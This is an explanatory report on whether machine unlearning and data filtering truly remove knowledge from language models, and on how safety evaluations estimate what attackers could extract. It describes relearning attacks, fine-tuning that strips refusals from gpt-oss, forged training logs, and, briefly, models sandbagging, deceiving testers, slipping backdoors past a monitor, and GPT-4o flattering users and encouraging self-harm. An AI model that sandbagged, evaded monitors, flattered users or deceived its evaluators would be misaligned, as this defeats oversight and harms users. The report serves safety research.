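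The researchers used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the unwanted text less probable while keeping other text probable. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell by no more than 5 per cent. They divided each collection of facts into five groups of 157 questions, fine-tuned the unlearned model on four and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning had used plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and the test used multiple-choice questions.

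The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after this fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the rate was at least 88 per cent for every unlearning method.

Lucky guesses make this ratio somewhat overstate the extractor's success. Suppose the original model scores 70 per cent on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 61.6 per cent. The recovery rate is then 88 per cent, but the unlearned model has regained a smaller share of the original's accuracy above chance, 81 per cent, though that is still most of it.

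The results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. If the original model got 98 per cent right, guessing would give a rate of about 26 per cent, so the model may have recovered few of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had stored the birthdays in a superficial way that is easy to reverse. An unlearning method may therefore look better when tested on facts taught for the experiment than on facts from pretraining, which are the ones developers usually want to remove.

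The birthdays also provided a check on the method. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2 per cent on the fifth group after training on the other four, so learning some of the birthdays helped very little in guessing the others.

Deeb and Roger also tested a published version of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. The prompts and probes in the 2025 study didn't recover the knowledge from models treated with RMU, but that doesn't show that the weights no longer contain it.

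In a harder test, they taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning on only the second half. The information therefore had to remain in the first half. The model also had to keep other people's birthdays, so it could not just stop answering birthday questions. Unlearning reduced its accuracy on the chosen birthdays from 98 to 35 per cent, but fine-tuning on some of them raised its accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent.

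A failed recovery would not have proved that the information was gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some might not uncover the others. The test also suits facts better than skills, because it would be hard to split programming into two halves so that training the model on one half didn't help with the other.

### Comparing with a model that never learned

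Suppose a model that was made to forget French regains it after 1,000 examples. That could mean the French was still there, or that 1,000 examples are enough to teach French to any model of this kind. To find out, a tester can give the same examples to a model that never learned French.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, compared image classifiers that were supposed to have forgotten one category with a model retrained without it. They tried to restore the category by training only each model's final layer, on artificial activations instead of pictures. They scored each model on how much of the category came back and how well it kept the others, then subtracted the retrained model's score. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some allowed more than the retrained model did. For the rest, the recovery could simply mean that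 a good image model learns new categories quickly.

The comparison covers only the relearning procedures someone has tried. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2026), Ha, Park and Yoon found that pictures from a "forgotten" category still formed a tight cluster in the models' internal features. Existing fine-tuning tests had mostly failed to restore the category without damaging the model. A new test that used the cluster restored the category from a handful of pictures.

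#### Matching outputs is not enough

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used small models to test whether an unlearned model that behaves exactly like one that never learned the material can be treated as equivalent to it. The researchers trained one model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until almost no difference remained.

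The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster, even though its outputs had matched the other model's. The same thing happened when they took a model that could multiply and divide and trained it to copy one that could only add and subtract.

A third model started from random weights and learned only by copying the English-only model's outputs (distillation). It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model had also been trained to copy those outputs, but it relearned Korean faster because it started from weights shaped by a billion tokens of Korean, and the copying had not undone all of that.

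Developers usually don't have a model that never learned the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and distilled the result into a fresh network. This network resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the unlearning had worked poorly. In arithmetic, for example, RMU left a model with 62 per cent accuracy on the skills it should have kept and 6.8 per cent on those it should have lost, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for the best method.

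Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

θ<sub>new</sub> = (1 − α)θ<sub>unlearned</sub> + αβ*N*

Here *N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 replaces it with a newly initialised network. Distillation then repairs the damaged model. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power that retraining needed. It required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. These results come from small models, and an attack longer than the 500 steps tested might reveal differences.

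### Leaving the material out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering at a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents related to dangerous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

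They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after training, and their performance on unrelated subjects had not suffered. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit-breaking, one of those methods, but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

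A model can score 46 per cent on the standard benchmark without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest option. To measure ignorance more accurately, the researchers left out questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, and also scored answers without showing the model the alternatives.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that other attacks might work better than theirs. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. Their unfiltered model was also fairly weak, because they stopped training once it passed 50 per cent on the standard benchmark. The results may therefore not carry over to much more capable models. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which need no specialist facts.

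Filtering has held up less well in protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues left a broad category of proteins out of training. This made the models worse on that category, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the omitted proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing for this, but the amount was modest even for the largest. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that the computing needed to undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would be cheap for someone who already had suitable data.

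Someone with the omitted data and enough computing power can teach a model what it never learned, and excess description length should then be high. The protein models therefore need not have retained the missing knowledge. A filtered model can lack knowledge and still acquire it through fine-tuning on a particular budget.

#### Filtering words, and training against them

Removing whole documents from the training data discards useful text and can miss short passages on the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction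 was about 1/30.

They also measured how much medical text each model had to be fine-tuned on to match an unfiltered one. At the largest size, a model unlearned with RMU was much worse at predicting medical text than the token-filtered model before fine-tuning, but it needed 13 times fewer tokens to catch up. The initial scores were therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it would take to undo the removal.

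In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with active suppression. They trained the model on filtered text, but every 50 steps they took one step that made it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Method | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1,030 million weights |
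|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the suppressed model needed about 20 times as much text to learn medicine as the model with document filtering alone, which had simply seen little medicine. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject it was supposed to keep.

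Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's original training data, which was roughly 20 billion tokens, or about 20 per weight. Glarou and Jaggi also measured success mainly by how well models predicted medical text. On questions about medicine, the suppressed model was no better protected than the token-filtered one by the end of the longest fine-tuning runs.

### Indistinguishable from a retrained model

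The last claim in the first table has an exact form. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part to forget, *A* the training method and *U* the unlearning method. Training involves random choices, so each way of making a model gives a range of possible models with different probabilities. The method *U* provides (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) is in *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*A*(*D* without *F*) is in *S*] + δ

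and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. *S* could be all the models that an examiner would label "unlearned". The number ε limits how much more often the examiner can give that label to unlearned models than to retrained ones, and δ allows for rare exceptions. If both are zero, the two ways of making a model give identical ranges. Retraining from scratch achieves this, but at the full cost of training.

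It follows that no examiner's advantage can exceed

(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1 + 2δ)/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 1)

With δ close to zero, this is 0.05 when ε is 0.1, 0.46 when ε is 1, and 0.91 when ε is 3. A certificate with ε at 3 means little, since an examiner who sees equal numbers of both kinds could still be right about 95 per cent of the time.

The limit can also be written in terms of the examiner's two error rates: α, the share of unlearned models labelled "retrained", and β, the share of retrained models labelled "unlearned". The definition requires α + e<sup>ε</sup>β to be at least 1 − δ. With ε at 0.1, an examiner who misses only 5 per cent of unlearned models must mislabel at least 86 per cent of retrained ones. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) uses these two error rates to prove that certified removal limits any adversary trying to infer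 what a model has unlearned, even one with unlimited computing power.

A weaker version considers only efficient examiners. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) calls a method computational unlearning if its output is computationally indistinguishable from a control model trained without the data, meaning that no efficient examiner can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The definition has white-box and black-box versions. It assumes an opponent who knows the training set and the unlearning method and may choose which data the developer has to delete. If that opponent can't tell the models apart, neither can any efficient examiner with less information.

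White-box indistinguishability implies that the unlearned model relearns no faster than the control, because a relearning test is an efficient way to examine a model. Black-box indistinguishability does not imply this, because two models can have similar outputs and still respond differently to training. Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model to produce outputs almost identical to the English-only model's, but brief training on Korean revealed a difference between them.

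Forgetting too much also reveals that a model has been altered. A model retrained without French might still get 60 of the 200 test words right because they resemble English ones. If the unlearned model gets only 10, the low score shows that somebody has tampered with it. Similarly, the suppressed models in *DETER* were easy to tell from filtered ones because they were so hard to teach. A developer who wants to keep people from using a dangerous skill might prefer such a model to one that perfectly imitates a retrained model.

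### Why a retrained model may still have the ability

Even a perfect certificate, with ε and δ both zero, guarantees only that the unlearned model is as capable as a retrained one. If retrained models average 60 words out of 200 on the French test, the unlearned models will too.

A model retrained after documents are deleted from its training data can learn from traces that the deletion missed. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents that contained an occasional French phrase. Its developers could get some basic French out of it by putting examples in the prompt. Deleting every French document from the training data would have left those phrases in place.

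A model can also work out missing facts from others. If a developer deletes every sentence that gives the World Health Organization's founding year but keeps one that mentions its fiftieth anniversary in 1998, the model can still get 1948 by subtraction. For this reason, Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess, but developers can't limit the dangerous knowledge they need to remove to such answers.

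Finally, someone can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer after reading a short scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit-breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but all of the defences failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

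How much this matters depends on the reason for removing the material. If someone wants a company to stop using their photographs, a model retrained without them may be exactly what they asked for. Ha and colleagues note that retraining is a less suitable standard for removing a concept, because it removes the effects of particular examples. To prevent people from getting French translations, the developer has to say what an extractor may use, including any dictionary, and measure the extractor's score.

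### Inspecting a model or checking how it was made

Some ways of hiding an ability can defeat every efficient examiner, so a record of a model's training can provide evidence that tests on the finished model cannot. A customer might ask for the training data, the order in which the developer used it, and copies of the weights saved during training. An auditor could then repeat some of the training steps and check that they lead from one saved copy to the next.

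Such a record can be false even when every step passes verification. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training usually averages the changes suggested by a small batch of examples. If two examples would change a weight by 3 and 5, the average is 4, the same as for two others that would change it by 2 and 6. Someone who has trained on the first pair can therefore log the second. With real image models, the researchers found replacement batches that reproduced training steps to within a small error.

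A company could use this trick to answer a deletion request without changing the model, by producing a training log in which the deleted example never appears. Thudi and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to call a particular set of weights "unlearned", because the same weights could come from training with or without the data. A company can usefully claim only that it ran a particular unlearning procedure, and it needs to let outsiders verify this. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which uses cryptography to prove that a program ran as stated.

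The argument doesn't affect certified removal, which already compares two procedures rather than two sets of weights. It also matters less for abilities than for personal data, because two models with identical weights can do the same things, whichever examples produced them. A forged log harms a customer worried about French because it is false evidence about what the weights can do.

Even if a record accurately shows that a filter ran, the filter may have missed some material. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 means no missed medical tokens and no false alarms. They found that a weaker classifier could still filter effectively if they set it to remove more text, though it then removed more harmless text too. The record also has to cover every later stage of training, since fine-tuning could put the filtered material back.

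Knowing a model's history helps an auditor decide how much weight to give a failed attempt to recover an ability. Suppose, with made-up figures, that there is an 80 per cent chance that usable French remains in an unlearned model and a 5 per cent chance that it remains in a model whose developer filtered out French from the start. Suppose also that a fine-tuning test detects such French 70 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that French remains falls to about 55 per cent for the unlearned model and 1.6 per cent for the filtered one. It would take five independent tests that found nothing to bring the unlearned model below 1.6 per cent. Similar tests usually aren't independent. The image classifiers, for example, resisted one kind of fine-tuning after another and then recovered the missing category from a few pictures.

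## Whose attempts should a safety evaluation stand in for?

Before a company releases a model, it wants to know what other people will be able to get the model to do, but its testers can only find out what they can get it to do themselves. Whether the model has a capability depends on who is trying to extract it, so the company has to decide which future users its testers represent.

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper limit on what a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors (deliberate security holes) that a model adds to a company's code each month. Testers can't count those in advance, so they build a similar task, get the model to score as high as they can on it, and extrapolate.

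### Limits on people and limits on the model

Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a person could achieve by prompting the model, fine-tuning it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous the model might become in use if something in its input triggers behaviour testers never saw.

With the password-locked French model, the first kind tests whether someone who wants good translations can get them. The second tests whether the model might start translating well without anyone trying to make it, perhaps because a customer pasted in a document that happened to contain the password.

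Both kinds of evaluation use prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. In the first, a test team stands in for a human adversary. In the second, testers replace the model with a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could. In one evaluation of the second kind, a red team prompted models to slip backdoors past a monitoring system while solving programming problems. The researchers used the results to estimate how many backdoors a model might insert in a real deployment.

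The second kind is harder to trust if the model may be sandbagging, because the developer has to argue that training would have removed the behaviour. A developer can also check whether the new model does much worse at a task than the trend from earlier models predicts. But many abilities don't follow a smooth trend, so a dip may not be a sign of sandbagging.

### When a test team is a fair substitute

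The argument for human-bounding elicitation is that if testers have at least the access, resources and skill of the people they stand in for, and they fail to get a dangerous result, those people will probably fail too.

Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably has more people than the whole pool of such terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled. The same team would be a poor substitute for everyone who works with open models.

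A large group of less skilled people can be more likely to get dangerous help from a model than a small team of skilled testers. Suppose each of 20 testers has a 5 per cent chance of finding a way to do so, independently of the others. The team then has a 64 per cent chance of finding one. If 1,000 outsiders each have an independent 1 per cent chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and that person can post the method online. Each tester is five times as likely to succeed as each outsider, but the team would need about 59 testers to have a 95 per cent chance.

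Skill at elicitation is also hard to carry over from one test to the next, so a team that got excellent results from last year's model may do badly with this year's. The UK AI Security Institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a goal for the company's internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Those programmes pay outsiders for the problems they report, so the company can compare what each group finds, which would directly test whether internal testers can stand in for outsiders.

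### From a chat window to a copy of the weights

For users who can reach the model only through an interface, testers can test a "helpful-only" version instead of searching for jailbreaks. This version is trained to answer requests that the public version would refuse. Testing it assumes that some user will find a jailbreak that works perfectly, so it may overstate what most users can get. The developer can also monitor these users, limit how much they use the model and close their accounts.

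If customers may fine-tune the model, the testers should fine-tune it too, with at least as much data as the service accepts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that fine-tuning services can override safety training even when the company does not release the weights. The company can inspect the examples that customers upload, but a customer may disguise harmful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists reliably detecting such disguises as an unsolved problem.

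Anyone who has the weights, including a thief, can switch off any filter around the model. They can also fine-tune it, delete parts of it, merge it with another model or edit its activations. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether finding suitable training data would be much of an obstacle.

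Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, divide the people who might use released weights into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agents around it
- well-resourced actors, with data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's.

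These groups can help one another. A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. If an evaluation of an open release represents only ordinary users' own attempts, it will therefore underestimate what those users can eventually do.

### Released weights stay the same while methods improve

Redwood Research doubts that any developer could find a substitute for the entire machine learning research community, which keeps inventing better ways to fine-tune models and build scaffolds. Redwood suggests forecasting those improvements and repeating the evaluation as they arrive.

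Repeating an evaluation is most useful when the developer still controls the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If a later test revealed a new danger, nobody could recall those copies.

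Testers on release day have only the methods available that day. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that new software around GPT-5.6 Sol could raise its score on the public games from 13 to 95 per cent without changing its weights. Costs can also fall. If extracting a skill costs $4 million today and the cost halves every year, it will cost $125,000 in five years, which far more people can afford.

A developer can allow for this by treating a model as dangerous before the testers reach the dangerous level. Choosing how much margin to leave requires forecasting other people's research, and the forecast matters more for an open release because the developer can't correct it later.

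### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that they had tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

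They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third area that OpenAI tracks, because they thought that the model was far from dangerous there and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss on specialist datasets and taught it to use a web browser while reasoning. They also had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges and five simulated computer networks for the final test.

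They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level.

#### What they found

Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it would not answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average.

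In cybersecurity, training hardly helped. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't use its browser in 74 per cent of attempts, and many of its failures came from poor time management or stopping too early. It scored below o3 on the professional challenges, and neither model completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

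The researchers concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, but that it did not advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

#### What they could not rule out

Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and included no previously unknown security flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. They had also filtered some dangerous biology out of the original training data and did not test whether training on it afterwards would help.

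The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models the way they fine-tuned gpt-oss, so the comparison is uneven. The result was convincing when another model won despite gpt-oss's extra training. But when gpt-oss won, that training may have been the reason, and an attacker could give it to the other model too.

OpenAI's team was a good substitute for most attackers of August 2025, but not for people who will have the same weights and better methods years later. Few developers have done even this much testing. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests.

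### What current rules ask testers to assume

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their elicitation must at least match the abilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario and the tools and scaffolds the model's normal users are likely to have. They must also try to prevent the model from deceiving them during tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses this requirement to compare eight developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek.

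The Code does not specify a fixed attacker, so a company that expects only novices to misuse its model has to match less capable attackers in its evaluations than one that plans for a professional team. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must also include a safety margin when deciding which risks are acceptable.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for help to individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, who want to make known types of chemical or biological weapon. For new types, the policy considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. For AI that automates research, it recommends that the industry protect against users backed by the most powerful states and against a developer's own employees.

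The policy is less specific about testing. It commits Anthropic to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk but sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning or number of attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its earlier evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models' capabilities.

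OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* targets severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as saying that it regards any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound.

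At OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, Critical, a person trying to extract the capability has much less to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, says Astra reached this level because it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Someone still has to provide "the right tools and access". The framework may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it.

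Tse and colleagues assume a stronger extractor for open releases than for models behind an interface. They would judge an openly released model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and would set a lower threshold for it. They recommend new tests whenever the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change materially.

| Rule | Extractor it assumes |
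|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The misuse actors in each risk scenario, and normal users with their usual tools |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical training |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs |
| OpenAI, High level in biology | Novices |
| OpenAI, Critical level in cybersecurity | Someone who provides tools and access but little guidance |
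| Tse and colleagues, open weights | A well-resourced actor who can fine-tune |

Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on a model's worst behaviour than ordinary testing does. That holds only if the simulated attacker is at least as capable as the real ones. Otherwise the result is still a lower bound, though higher and more useful than the one from ordinary testing.

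They also recommend releasing some models in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, first letting vetted security partners test it, then offering wider access through an interface, and finally publishing the weights. Each stage lets more people try to extract capabilities and find problems while the developer can still stop the release.

### Do worst-case tests overstate the risk?

Few attackers have millions of dollars and OpenAI's training software, and those who do might find it easier to hire experts. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. A model with a high test score may also be of little use in practice. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code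 for flaws, but would risk being discovered on a live system. A developer who withheld every model with an alarming worst-case score would also deprive researchers and small companies of useful tools.

These are good reasons not to treat a worst-case score as a forecast of harm. Risk also depends on how many people could repeat the procedure and would want to. But the score is a sensible place to start. If a very strong team fails, the developer has less need to test what weaker ones can do. The gpt-oss result, for example, supported a decision to release the model. If the team succeeds, the developer can repeat the test with less money, data and skill to find out how many people could do the same. With open weights, the number of capable attackers matters less, because one of them can publish a modified model for others to use.

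Comparing a new model with those already available is another way to avoid overstating its risk. However, if each of ten releases scores 2 points higher than the one before, the total rise is 20 points, even though no single release looked important. Wallace et al. and Tse et al. both warn about such gradual increases.

### A form for reporting an evaluation

A worst-case test doesn't suit every purpose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that elicitation should reach a level relevant to the evaluation's objective. The document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. The guidance advises evaluators to record the model version, the settings they tried and rejected, the number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on. As a starting point,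 it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to improve the procedure and keeping the rest for the final score.

The form below adds the extractor's resources to those details. The entries describe the cybersecurity half of the gpt-oss study.

| Entry | Cybersecurity test of gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Model | A near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, at its highest reasoning effort |
| Task | Professional capture-the-flag challenges and five simulated networks, all kept out of training |
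| Threshold | The scores of o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High level |
| Access | Full weights, fine-tuning, a terminal, and a browser that blocked sites with solutions |
| Data | 264 easier challenges |
| Compute | An imagined attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars, and 12 attempts per challenge |
| Skill | OpenAI researchers using the company's own reinforcement learning methods |
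| Date | August 2025 |
| Result | Below o3 on the professional challenges, and no network completed without hints |

The compute entry is the weakest, because an attacker's assumed budget differs from what the testers spent, and a fuller report would give both. Later evaluators can use the date and skill entries to see what to update. They can keep the same weights and challenges but use whatever training methods and scaffolds attackers have by then.
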